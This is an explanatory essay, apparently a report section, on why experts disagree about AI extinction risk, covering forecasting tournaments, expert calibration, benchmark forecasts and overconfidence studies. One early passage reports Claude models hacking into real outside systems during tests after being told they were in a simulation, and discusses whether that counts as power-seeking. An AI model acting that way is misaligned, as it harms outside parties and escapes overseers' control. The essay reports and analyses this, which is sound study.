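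At least one of the cruxes has been settled since then. The mathematics question would count as a "yes" if AI supplied the key pieces of a solution to the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved Hilbert problem or an unsolved Millennium Prize problem. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Millennium problem on the equations of fluid flow. About 10,000 AI agents had found it in 88 hours ("Why would you ruin your career?", Live Science, September 2026). Both groups had thought such a result unlikely, the concerned group more so than the sceptics, but by their own account it should barely change their estimates. The result is evidence against the view that present methods can't produce original reasoning, though LeCun's objection is more about the physical world than about mathematics.

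It can be hard to tell whether a crux has been settled. Another crux is whether developers will try to disable or destroy an expensive AI system after it seeks power, which includes hacking on its own initiative. "An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents" (Anthropic, September 2026) described Claude models that broke into real outside systems during tests, after being told that they were in a simulation. A concerned reader may count this as power-seeking, while a sceptic may think the models did roughly what their testers had asked. Even if it counts, the developers would also have to shut the system down because of it for the answer to be yes.

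People may also be unreliable at predicting how they will update their views. Most of the crux forecasts took ten minutes or less. After ten minutes' thought, the median concerned participant put the risk at 37% if AI caused two large and growing disasters by 2030. When the institute asked again and recommended spending an hour, the median was 17%, below the group's original estimate. Concerned participants also tended to say that new policies would hardly affect their views, but some of them lowered their estimates that same spring because governments were paying attention.

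### Facts, forecasts or values?

Koçak and colleagues found little sign that the two sides of the dispute about extinction have conflicting values, although opponents in public arguments often accuse each other of having the wrong ones. In an analysis first released in December 2025 and revised in September 2026, they used language models to break down what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast had said about AI into conclusions and the premises behind them. They then paired optimistic conclusions about existential risk with pessimistic ones and looked for where the reasoning conflicted.

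The count included only root disagreements, meaning those that would remain if the pair settled everything else. About 40% of these concerned causes, such as whether a more capable system will resist control. Another 26% concerned forecasts, 19% current facts and 11% values. LeCun and Yampolskiy agree that extinction would be terrible, but they disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, whether a world full of well-behaved AI systems could recover from the failure of a bad one, and whether the long history of people inventing countermeasures applies to a disaster that nobody survives.

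The method can detect conflicts over values. In the same podcasts' arguments about AI companions, a third of the disagreements were about values, because guests differed over whether a relationship with a machine is worth having even if it makes people less lonely.

These percentages are a rough guide. Podcast guests are not a sample of AI researchers, and about three quarters of the conclusions relied on at least one unstated premise that the language models had to fill in. Two human reviewers had no reservations about 196 of the 200 arguments they checked, which suggests the models did that step well, but deciding whether two people disagree about a cause or about a fact takes more judgement.

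Koçak and colleagues also sorted premises into only five types, none of which covers the disagreement that Rosenberg and colleagues found most fundamental, over what counts as good evidence. The concerned participants were willing to rely on theoretical arguments with several steps. The sceptics thought that such arguments usually fail in a complicated world, and wanted to see dangerous behaviour first. This is close to Steinhardt's contrast, but most of these sceptics were superforecasters, not engineers, so the engineering approach can't come only from a career spent building AI systems.

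### An audience that did move

Argument can change minds quickly in other settings. In March 2026 Soares spoke at Harvard for 13 minutes about his and Yudkowsky's book, talked for about 35 minutes with Greg Kestin, a physicist who raised counterarguments, and then took questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, by Kestin and Soares, compares survey answers from 89 people who responded both before and after the event. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment rose from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band.

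The change in the median makes the effect look larger than it was. Most people, 61%, stayed in the same band, and the mean rose by about six percentage points. Newcomers to the subject were the most likely to raise their estimates:

| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Went up | Went down |
|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% |
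| Expert, by their own description | 10 | 0% | 20% |

The 20% of experts whose answers went down were two people, too few to support any conclusion about experts. The audience was self-selected, and respondents were told in the survey to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded. Some people may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, and nobody checked whether the change lasted.

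Still, the pattern fits the idea that arguments mostly affect people who haven't heard them before. Someone who has already weighed a point has no reason to change an estimate on hearing it again. The result doesn't show that the newcomers moved towards the truth, because they heard one side's best advocate and an hour with LeCun might have moved them the other way.

### Why did months of argument change so little?

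The institute's studies can't rule out stubbornness as an explanation for the disagreement. Participants were sorted into opposing groups, and several were dissatisfied with the people in the other group. But they don't seem to have been completely closed-minded. They named evidence that would change their minds, and some did change their minds when governments reacted to GPT-4.

The institute's choice of participants made agreement less likely. It recruited the sceptics from participants in the 2022 tournament who had given AI extinction less than a 1% chance, so they were unlikely to include anyone whom the tournament had persuaded to worry. The institute chose the concerned participants partly because they could present the case for worry well, and such people have usually heard the standard objections. The study shows that committed, well-informed opponents are hard to persuade, but randomly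 chosen AI researchers might be easier.

People with different starting beliefs can also respond sensibly to the same evidence and remain far apart. Suppose something happens that is ten times as likely if AI is going to cause a catastrophe as it is otherwise. A sceptic who put the chance of catastrophe at 0.1% should raise it to about 1%, and a concerned person who put it at 25% should raise it to about 77%. The gap between them would triple. To bring the sceptic up to 25%, the evidence would have to be more than 300 times as likely if catastrophe is coming as it is otherwise.

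The two groups started from very different beliefs. The sceptics began by observing that the world usually changes slowly and that humanity has survived for hundreds of thousands of years. The concerned participants began by observing that many large animals died out after humans, a more intelligent species, arrived. Both accepted that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about whether the extraordinary claim was that AI would kill everyone or that people would survive alongside something much smarter than they are.

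Each side could also make the other's prediction look improbable by breaking it into steps. If extinction requires five things to go wrong, each with a 50% chance, its probability is only about 3%. The same arithmetic gives survival a 3% chance if it requires five things to go right. The two sides disagree about which outcome needs the long chain of events, and the calculation can't settle that.

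Decisive evidence would eventually overcome even large differences in starting beliefs, as it does in most of science, but the participants had none. Resolving their best crux would probably close about a twentieth of the gap, and most of the 2030 questions were about events that hadn't happened yet. Different background beliefs and weak evidence are enough to explain why the two sides didn't converge, so outsiders can't conclude from the continuing disagreement that one side has refused to listen. One side could still be more reasonable, if its background beliefs are much better supported.

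## Have AI experts forecast AI well?

Outsiders who can't judge which camp has the better arguments can check who has predicted AI better so far. Specialists have forecast AI's abilities better than skilled generalists, though both groups expected slower progress than occurred. But in the largest tournament on these questions, accurate and inaccurate forecasters were equally worried about extinction.

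### When to trust expert intuition

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein set out to write about their disagreement and found that they mostly agreed. Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting experts' mistakes, while Klein had studied people such as fire commanders, who often make good decisions in seconds.

Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, treat intuition as recognition. A situation reminds the expert of earlier cases, and the answer comes from memory. This works only if the situation contains reliable cues and the expert has had enough practice, with good feedback, to learn them.

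Nurses who care for sick newborns meet both conditions, and some can detect an infection before blood tests do. Stock traders don't, because if public information predicted a share's price, the price would already reflect it. A trader may still feel as confident as a nurse. Kahneman and Klein therefore advise judging an intuition by the conditions in which the expert learned it and ignoring the expert's confidence.

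Most professionals, probably including AI researchers, meet the conditions for some of their tasks and not for others. Auditors may be good at checking unpaid invoices and much worse at noticing fraud, and weather forecasters predict rain better than hail.

Training a model meets both conditions, since researchers soon find out whether a change worked. The largest training runs are a partial exception, because even a rich company does few of them.

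Predicting next year's score on a benchmark, a standard test for AI systems, only partly meets the conditions. Scores often follow a trend, and researchers learn the result within a year. But a researcher gets only a few dozen such results in a career, and the tests keep changing as AI systems master the old ones.

Predicting an unprecedented catastrophe meets neither condition. AI has never caused an extinction, so nobody has learned which signs come before one. This counts equally against LeCun's sense that things will be fine and Yampolskiy's that they won't.

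Experience can also teach the wrong lesson. Kahneman and Klein describe an early 20th-century physician who was good at predicting which patients would develop typhoid. He examined their tongues without washing his hands between patients, so he was infecting them. AI researchers face milder versions of this problem. Engineers have seen only AI failures that humanity survived, and safety researchers who design tests to provoke bad behaviour will see a lot of it.

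Explicit reasoning, unlike intuition, can succeed without these conditions. An engineer can calculate that a new kind of bridge will collapse without having seen one fall. Arguments about AI risk could be sound in the same way, but then people should judge the argument and give little weight to the gut feeling of the person making it.

### Tetlock's political experts

The best-known evidence about expert forecasting comes from politics. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist, followed 284 experts for about 20 years and published the results in 2005. According to Collins's *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, the experts typically had a doctorate and averaged 12 years' experience. Most questions offered three outcomes, such as a government losing power, keeping it or strengthening its position, and the experts said how likely each was. Some accounts put the total at 28,000 predictions and others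 at more than 82,000, probably because the larger figure counts each outcome separately.

The average expert did only slightly better than someone who gave all three outcomes the same chance, a strategy Tetlock compared to a chimpanzee throwing darts. Cato Unbound's *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance* (2011), an essay by Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner, adds that experts did slightly worse than a simple rule that always predicted more of the same. Formal statistical models did better than everyone. Experts predicted no better in their own field than well-informed people from other fields did.

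These results suggest that knowledge improves forecasts up to about the level of an attentive newspaper reader, and adds little after that. People often retell them as proof that experts know nothing, which goes too far, because the experts easily beat a group of Berkeley undergraduates. The economist Bryan Caplan has also pointed out that Tetlock's test helped the chimpanzee by asking hard questions and offering only sensible answers, which left out absurd predictions such as an economy growing by a million per cent.

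Tetlock found one trait that separated good forecasters from bad ones. He called people who explain most things with one big idea "hedgehogs", and people who combine many smaller ideas and often change their minds "foxes". Foxes were more accurate. When events proved them wrong, foxes changed their views 59% as much as probability theory required, and hedgehogs only 19%. Political opinions, optimism and pessimism made no difference.

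Hedgehogs did worst on long-range forecasts in their own speciality. Tetlock said in WNYC Studios' *The Guessing Game* that "the more knowledge that expert has, the worse, interestingly, it becomes," because hedgehogs use what they know to justify increasingly extreme predictions. According to a summary of Tetlock's (2007) talk, *Why Foxes Are Better Forecasters Than Hedgehogs*, hedgehogs did worse than interested amateurs.

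Both sides of the dispute about AI probably include hedgehogs. Yampolskiy argues that disaster is nearly certain because nobody can control a superintelligence, and LeCun has long held that language models are a dead end. Their confidence is a reason for caution, but it doesn't show that either is wrong. Hedgehogs in Tetlock's study made many bad far-fetched predictions, but they also made some of the best ones, such as the civil war in Yugoslavia. Winston Churchill was right about Nazi Germany very early but badly wrong about self-government for India.

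Tetlock found that the average of the hedgehogs' forecasts beat 95% of the individual hedgehogs, because their extreme errors partly cancelled out. ESPAI's combined forecasts may likewise be better than most of the individual answers. But averaging can't remove an error that nearly everybody shares, such as one that comes from similar training.

### Forecasts over 25 years

Kahneman and Klein concluded from Tetlock's study that long-term political forecasting is impossible. Tetlock disagrees, and has since found some evidence against this. In 1988 and 1997 he asked specialists and generalists which countries would acquire nuclear weapons over the next 5, 10 and 25 years, and in 1997 he also asked about changes to national borders. The last forecasts came due in 2022. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues,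 2023) reports that the specialists beat the generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders.

This is a modest result. Tetlock and colleagues admit that their samples were small and that the forecasters had to rush. They also deliberately chose things that change slowly, with 5% to 25% of cases changing over 25 years. AI has changed much faster, and there are no past cases of AI causing extinction from which to calculate a rate.

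Tetlock and colleagues also describe a common mistake in estimating long-run risk, which is to form an impression of how dangerous something is and hardly adjust it for the length of time. If the chance of a nuclear war is 1% every year, the chance of at least one in a century is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, but many people give an answer much closer to 1%.

ESPAI's respondents may have overlooked the time frame they were asked about. Their median estimate for the chance of human extinction or similar disempowerment was 5% both within 100 years and with no time limit. These answers are consistent if nearly all the risk falls within the next century. But if the risk stayed at 5% per century, it would add up to about 40% over a thousand years.

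### Early predictions about AI

Researchers have been predicting the arrival of human-level AI since the 1950s. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed 95 of these predictions in their 2012 paper *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing to*. They couldn't distinguish the experts' predictions from those of non-experts. Both groups most often said that human-level AI was 15 to 25 years away, and people whose predicted dates had already passed had given similar estimates.

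Nobody had built a human-level AI, so the experts had no practice at recognising when one was near. The predictions also came from people who had chosen to make them in public, so their views may not represent what most researchers thought at the time.

### ESPAI's milestones

ESPAI provides a better test, because a broad group of researchers answered questions about specific achievements. The 2023 survey listed 39 tasks, and about 250 people estimated when each would be "feasible", meaning that one of the best-funded laboratories could, if it chose to, spend less than a year building a system to do it.

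The table compares the forecasts for four of these tasks with later events. Each forecast is the date by which respondents collectively gave the task at least a 50% chance.

| Task | 2023 forecast | What has happened | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solve a long-standing problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem | Around 2050 | OpenAI's AI agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026 | More than 20 years early |
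| Match the best entrants in the Putnam, a university mathematics contest | By 2035 | A DeepSeek model scored 118 out of 120 on a past paper in November 2025, when the best human score was 90 | Early |
| Fine-tune an open-source language model without help | By 2028 | By the end of 2025, AI had passed a human expert baseline on a set of research tasks that included fine-tuning | Early |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker | By 2033 | Robots have folded laundry in demonstrations | Not yet due |

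The date for the mathematics problem is approximate. Grace and colleagues report that respondents expected AI to write a bestselling novel 20 years before it solved a long-standing mathematical problem. AI solved such a problem less than three years after the survey.

None of these four tasks is late yet, because the forecast date for laundry is still years away. In the 2016 survey, though, researchers were too optimistic about laundry, giving AI a 50% chance of managing it by about 2022. They were too pessimistic about high-school history essays, which they expected AI to manage in 2026. GPT-4 got the top grade in the American advanced placement exam in US history, which includes essays, in early 2023.

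Researchers therefore seem to have underestimated AI's progress in mathematics and writing, and overestimated its progress on at least one physical task. People concerned about long-run risk can point to reasoning abilities that arrived earlier than forecast, and sceptics can point to robotics, where they expected slow progress.

Grace and colleagues also report that, of the 18 tasks that appeared in 2016, 15 had a later forecast in the newer surveys. Part of this shift comes from the survey's design rather than from AI progressing more slowly than researchers had expected in 2016. AI Impacts kept tasks on the list even if AI could already do them, and a respondent in 2023 could hardly give a date in the past. For example, a program called Pluribus beat leading poker professionals in 2019, but AI Impacts still asked in 2023 when AI would be able to win the World Series of Poker.

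A forecaster who gives AI a 50% chance of doing a task by 2050 may also give it a 10% chance by 2030, so one early success doesn't prove the forecast wrong. Repeated errors in the same direction are harder to attribute to chance.

### Scoring the persuasion tournament

The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament allows a direct comparison between specialists and superforecasters. By 2025, 38 of its 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025) gives the probabilities each group assigned to the actual outcomes of four AI questions.

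| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| The actual top score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| The actual top score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| The actual top score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |

Both groups were surprised, the superforecasters more so. On average they had given these outcomes a 9.7% chance, and the experts 24.6%.

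The Brier score is a common way to measure such errors. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability, written as a fraction, and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecast scores 0, a completely confident mistake scores 1, and an answer of 50% always scores 0.25.

For the Olympiad gold medal, the superforecasters' score is (1 − 0.023)², or about 0.95, and the experts' is (1 − 0.086)², or about 0.84. Both did far worse than someone who had answered 50%. If AI had failed to win gold, the superforecasters would have scored 0.0005 and the experts 0.007, and both would have looked excellent.

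Another version of the score adds up the errors for "yes" and "no", which doubles all these numbers. A US intelligence agency's forecasting tournament used that version from 2011 to 2015, according to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*.

When forecasts are scored by squared error, a forecaster gets the lowest expected score, which is the best one, by saying what she believes. Suppose she believes that an event has a 10% chance. If she says 10%, her expected score is 0.1 × 0.9² + 0.9 × 0.1², or 0.09. If she says 0% to sound decisive, it is 0.10, and if she says 30% to sound worried, it is 0.13.

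A single score can't show that someone is a bad forecaster, because events with a 2.3% chance should happen about one time in 43. The score is useful only over many questions, so it can't settle the dispute about extinction. If AI hasn't killed everyone by 2100, a sceptic who said 0.1% will score 0.000001 and a concerned person who said 25% will score 0.06. Anyone alive to compare the scores will find that the sceptic did better, even if humanity survived by luck.

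### Who was more accurate overall?

The experts' advantage disappeared when the Forecasting Research Institute looked at all 38 questions, which also covered climate technology, nuclear weapons and biological weapons. Experts forecasting in their own field and superforecasters were almost equally accurate, and the small differences between groups could easily have been due to chance. Both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, whose typical score would have been at about the 3rd percentile in the tournament.

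The climate questions suggest that the AI experts may have done better on AI partly because experts expected faster technological progress than superforecasters did. The median expert expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the median superforecaster expected $4.50. It actually cost $7.50. Experts also expected machines to remove 0.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million.

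In both fields, experts expected more from the technology than superforecasters did. This made their forecasts more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate. The AI experts may have known something that superforecasters didn't, or they may have shared an enthusiasm for their field and happened to be right this time.

Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. Tetlock's political experts had failed to beat similar rules decades earlier. This tournament favored the rules because many questions were about slow trends or unlikely events that didn't happen. Combining forecasts improved accuracy, as it had in Tetlock's study, and the median forecast was much more accurate than a typical individual's.

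The institute had hoped that accuracy on these questions would show whose estimates of long-run risk to trust. It found that the correlations between participants' accuracy and their risk estimates were close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The risk estimates of the most accurate quarter of forecasters give outsiders no reason to side with either camp.

This is a weak test because it used only 38 questions, and most of them weren't about AI. More of the questions can be scored in 2030, including whether Nick Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

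Superforecasters seem to have changed their minds about AI more than experts have. On the LEAP panel, superforecasters' expectations of AI's impact by 2040 rose about twice as much as experts' did between summer 2025 and spring 2026, though from a lower starting point. Superforecasters now expect some milestones sooner than experts do. In the Forecasting Research Institute's spring survey, the median superforecaster expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2028, while the median expert expected this by 2030. This larger shift is what we would expect from Tetlock's research on foxes, though it doesn't yet show that the superforecasters' new forecasts are better.

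### Forecasts for 2025

A more recent group did much better at predicting benchmarks. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) describes a survey in which 421 people predicted what AI would achieve by the end of 2025. They answered between November 30, 2024 and January 20, 2025. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, later reviewed the results with the survey's organisers.

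The respondents weren't typical AI researchers. Most had heard about the survey through social media or a newsletter about AI. Nearly three quarters had some experience in AI, but most of those had five years or less. Half of them expected HLMI by 2030, and three quarters gave it more than a 10% chance of leading to an extremely bad outcome such as extinction.

| Measure | When the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
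|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks; 1 is a human expert baseline) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
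| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The FrontierMath forecast looks almost perfect partly because some forecasters answered after OpenAI announced, in December 2024, that its o3 model had scored about 24%. Binksmith and colleagues report that this score was already higher than the median forecast for the end of 2025 among people who had answered before the announcement. Later respondents gave much higher forecasts, and without them the group would have badly underestimated progress in mathematics, as other experts had.

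Forecasters did worse on AI's effects outside benchmarks. They expected revenue to more than triple, but their forecast was only about half the actual figure. Part of the error came from the survey's starting figure, which used OpenAI's August revenue, but Epoch AI estimates that correcting it would have closed only a small part of the gap. Forecasters also expected public concern to rise much more than it did.

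In response to one of the survey's questions about dangerous abilities, forecasters gave a 30% chance that OpenAI's models would reach the company's "high" risk level for helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Epoch AI judged that the models had reached that level, because GPT-5.2 could give meaningful help to people with only basic training.

This group was worried about AI and fairly accurate, but that doesn't show that worry makes people accurate. Epoch AI found that people who expected HLMI after 2030 did slightly better than people who expected it by then, though the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Someone can expect rapid progress on benchmarks and still think that benchmarks are a poor measure of how close human-level AI is.

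### From capabilities to danger

People concerned about AI risk often cite these surprises as a reason to worry more, since experts who keep underestimating AI may also be underestimating its danger. But the failed forecasts were about what AI can do and when. Estimates of long-run risk also depend on what people expect to happen once very capable AI exists.

Suppose a researcher thinks AI has a 50% chance of surpassing humans by 2100, and that if it does, there is a 2% chance of catastrophe. Her overall estimate of the risk is 1%. If recent progress convinces her that the chance of such AI is 90%, her overall estimate rises to 1.8%. It can't rise above 2% unless she also changes her mind about what such systems would do or whether people could control them.

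Greater confidence in AI progress would raise many sceptics' risk estimates even less. The sceptics in the 2023 adversarial collaboration already gave a median 90% chance that AI would outperform humans at nearly all economically relevant work by 2100. Becoming certain of this would raise a risk estimate of 0.12% only to about 0.13%.

Fast progress can still affect the second part of the calculation indirectly. Those sceptics were counting on people having centuries to learn from small failures. If people have 20 years instead of 400, they will get far fewer chances to correct mistakes, and the 2% or 0.1% should rise. The size of the increase depends on how hard such systems are to control, which none of these forecasting questions measured.

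The surprises should therefore matter most to people who are calm because they think AI will remain limited. Someone who dismissed the risk because machines would never do original mathematics can no longer give that reason. Narayanan and Kapoor's confidence rests more on slow adoption and on people's ability to restrict and monitor AI systems. The revenue figures are some evidence against slow adoption, but a mathematical proof provides very little evidence about whether monitoring will work.

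## Are experts overconfident, and does knowledge cure it?

People can make many mistakes and still be well calibrated if they know how likely they are to be wrong. Most experts psychologists have tested misjudged their chance of being wrong. Their knowledge made them more accurate but also more confident, so the facts surprised them about as often as they surprised novices. The clearest exceptions are people such as weather forecasters, who make similar forecasts every day and soon see the results.

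### Three kinds of overconfidence

*The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) separates three things that psychologists have called "overconfidence." People overestimate themselves when they think they did better than they did, like a student who believes she got five answers right when she got three. They overplace themselves when they rank themselves too high compared with others. They are overprecise when they are too sure that their beliefs are accurate. If a person is 90% sure that each range she gives contains the right answer, about nine in ten of the ranges should contain it. If only half do, she is overprecise, whether her guesses were too high or too low.

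Overestimation and overplacement can move in opposite directions as a task gets harder. A student might expect everyone to score about 5 out of 10 on a quiz. If the quiz is very hard and everyone scores 1, she can tell that it went badly, but some of her guesses may have been right, so she estimates that she scored 2. She knows even less about how the others did, so her estimate for them stays closer to 5, at 3. She has overestimated her score, yet she wrongly thinks she did worse than everyone else. If the quiz is very easy and everyone scores 9, she might estimate 8 for herself and 7 for the others. She has then underestimated her score but wrongly thinks she beat them.

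Moore and Healy found this pattern among 82 students who each took 18 ten-question quizzes. On the hard quizzes, they scored 0.7 on average and thought they had scored 1.5, but rated themselves 1.4 points too low relative to another participant. On the easy quizzes, they scored 8.9 and thought they had scored 8.6, but rated themselves 0.5 points too high in that comparison. They were overprecise at every level of difficulty. Ranges they were about 90% confident in contained the true score 73% of the time.

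Forecasting the long-run effects of AI is very hard, so by this theory researchers should overestimate how well they can do it but underrate themselves compared with other forecasters. The people who argue about AI in public don't seem to underrate themselves, but researchers who do may avoid public debate. Of the three kinds of overconfidence, overprecision is the most relevant to estimates of long-run risk, because a probability close to 0% or 100% implies near certainty.

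### More accurate, but just as overconfident

McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv (2008), in *Overconfidence in interval estimates*, tested whether expertise reduces overprecision. They asked 43 information technology (IT) professionals and 92 students at the University of California, San Diego 40 questions, half about the IT industry and half about the university, so each group was expert on one half and novice on the other. For each question, participants gave a range they were 90% sure contained the answer.

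When the answers were percentages, the experts' ranges contained the truth 44% of the time and the novices' 41%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The experts knew more, and their ranges were centred closer to the truth, but their ranges were also narrower, which cancelled out the advantage. For example, if the right answer is 40%, a novice might guess 60% and give a range of 44% to 76%. An expert might guess 50%, which is twice as close, but give a range of 42% to 58%, which is half as wide, so both ranges would miss the right answer.

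Experts did somewhat better than students on questions about quantities, such as the number of undergraduates (43% against 36%). McKenzie and colleagues suspect this was because the students couldn't make their ranges wide enough for IT figures that ran into the billions.

Another 136 students then predicted the results for the percentage questions. They expected the novices' ranges to contain the truth 48% of the time, which was close to the actual result, but they overestimated the experts, expecting 75%. Outsiders who take an expert's stated confidence at face value may be making the same mistake.

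Earlier studies had also mostly found professionals overconfident. When people in advertising, oil and money management gave ranges with 90% or 95% confidence, the ranges typically contained the truth 40% to 60% of the time. Professional currency forecasters' ranges contained the truth no more often than novices' ranges did. Auditors did far better, with 93% of their 98% ranges containing the truth, but researchers had first trained them in probability and let them revise their answers.

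Experts who give narrow ranges may be trying to be useful rather than reasoning badly. If a house sells for $525,000, most buyers would rather have had an estimate of $480,000 to $520,000, which is wrong, than one of $200,000 to $800,000, which is right. Yaniv and Foster, in *Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation*, describe this as a trade-off between being accurate and being informative. Mandelkern and a co-author think this trade-off explains many of the findings on overprecision. Still, anyone who takes "90% sure" literally will find the true value outside the range far more than 10% of the time.

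### Physicists' error bars

IT professionals filling in a survey have little reason to be careful about their ranges, but physicists have a strong reason because other physicists will use and check their results. Physicists publish each measurement with an uncertainty, often drawn on a graph as an error bar. If they have judged the uncertainty correctly and errors follow the usual bell curve, the true value should differ from the measured value by more than three times the stated uncertainty in only about one in 370 measurements.

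Henrion and Fischhoff (2002, first published in 1986) showed in *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants* that physicists have often made their error bars too small. They compared old values of physical constants with later, much more accurate ones. For example, Robert Millikan's 1912 measurement of the electron's charge was off by only 0.6%, but that was three times the uncertainty he reported. He had relied on a faulty value for the viscosity of air.

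Bailey (2016), in *Not Normal*, confirmed the pattern on a much larger scale, using 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities in physics, medicine and other fields. He compared pairs of measurements of the same quantity and counted how often the two differed by more than their combined uncertainty allowed. The table shows his results for seven physical constants and for medical research.

| Disagreement larger than | Expected from a bell curve | Physical constants | Medical research |
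|---|---|---|---|
| 1 combined uncertainty | 32% | 42% | 47% |
| 2 | 4.6% | 22% | 18% |
| 3 | 0.27% | 14% | 7.4% |
| 5 | 0.00006% | 7.8% | 2.0% |

Scientists' stated uncertainties predicted small disagreements between measurements fairly well but large ones very badly. For physical constants, disagreements of three times the stated uncertainty happened about fifty times as often as expected, and disagreements of five times the uncertainty happened over 100,000 times as often. These rates are so high partly because one of the constants, the strength of gravity, is notoriously hard to measure.

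Some of these errors come from causes that nobody has thought of. For the first five years of the LEP particle collider near Geneva, physicists measuring the mass of a particle called the Z boson did not consider the effect of local trains. Better monitoring then revealed unexpected changes in the collider's magnetic field, and after much investigation physicists traced them to electric current leaking from the railway. They could not have included this effect in their error bars before they knew it mattered.

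Better knowledge did not make physicists' stated uncertainties more realistic. In *Uncertainty Estimates in Scientific Models*, Shlyakhter (1994) followed decades of measurements of how long a neutron survives before it decays. The results moved closer to the modern value, but physicists shrank their stated uncertainties at about the same rate, so their errors stayed about as large relative to those uncertainties. McKenzie and colleagues later found the same pattern among IT professionals.

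Forecasts were worse than measurements. Shlyakhter checked official US forecasts of 1990 energy production and use, which gave low, central and high estimates for each part of the economy. In 47 of the 182 cases forecast in 1983, the real figure was more than a hundred times as far from the central estimate as the forecasters' range allowed. The 1987 forecasts were somewhat more accurate but had narrower ranges, so real figures far outside the range were about as common. Energy forecasts are more like forecasts of AI risk than measurements of physical constants are, because they depend on technology, markets and government policy.

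Bailey also found that physics measurements published close together in time agreed more than those published far apart. This suggests that shared methods, or knowing what answer to expect, made the results more similar. The same could happen to AI researchers' views, whether or not they are worried about long-run risk.

### Forgotten details and invented terms

People can also be wrong about how well they understand their own subject. In Fisher and Keil's studies (*The Curse of Expertise*, 2016), people judged how well they could explain various topics and then tried to write full explanations. More educated people judged themselves accurately on familiar, everyday topics. But they overrated how well they could explain topics related to what they had studied at college, because they had forgotten many of the details without noticing.

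Working scientists use their material every day and are less likely to forget it, so this result may apply best to things that researchers learned once and rarely use. An example might be the argument for instrumental convergence for a machine-learning engineer, or how training changes a neural network for a philosopher. In a survey, researchers could give their p(doom), write out step by step how AI would cause a catastrophe or how people would prevent one, and then give their p(doom) again. Those who had overrated their understanding might become less certain.

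People who feel knowledgeable sometimes claim to know things that don't exist, which psychologists call overclaiming. In *When Knowledge Knows No Bounds*, Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning (2015) gave participants lists of financial terms that included invented ones, such as "pre-rated stocks". The better people thought they were at finance, the more invented terms they claimed to recognise, even when their actual knowledge was the same. The link was specific to each subject, so people who felt expert in biology overclaimed in biology. Confidence itself seems to be part of the cause. In one experiment, an easy geography quiz made people feel expert, and they then claimed to know more non-existent places than people who had taken a hard one.

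These results are about *feeling* like an expert, and real expertise seems to protect people from this kind of overconfidence. In a follow-up study, *Does expertise protect against overclaiming false knowledge?*, Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning (2024) found that true experts were less likely to overclaim, while people who merely saw themselves as experts were more likely to.

Overclaiming could affect surveys of AI researchers. All eight terms in Field's survey were real, so he couldn't tell who was exaggerating their knowledge. If people exaggerated at random, the link between knowledge and worry would look weaker than it is. If worried people exaggerated their knowledge of safety terms more than others did, the link would look stronger than it is. Adding two or three invented terms to the list would be an easy way to detect exaggeration.

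### Where experts are well calibrated

Weather forecasters are the standard example of well-calibrated experts. When American forecasters say there is a 70% chance of rain, it rains about 70% of the time. According to *Overconfidence over the lifespan*, practice with prompt, clear feedback reduces overconfidence, while experience alone may not. Forecasters also have to state a number, though Issues in Science and Technology's *Communicating Uncertainty* mentions that some still occasionally try to stop giving probabilities of rain.

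Knowledge can help even without daily practice. *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* describes a survey in which experts and members of the public predicted infections and deaths by the end of the year. The experts gave ranges they thought had a 75% chance of containing the outcome, but fewer than half did. The public was less accurate and even more overconfident, including the quarter who scored highest on a test of numerical skill.

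The results are therefore mixed on whether experts are better calibrated than novices, but in all of the studies, experts who lack good feedback are usually too certain that their estimates are accurate. An AI researcher who is as well calibrated as a weather forecaster about next week's experiment might still be as badly calibrated as an energy forecaster about the year 2100.

### Who is trespassing?

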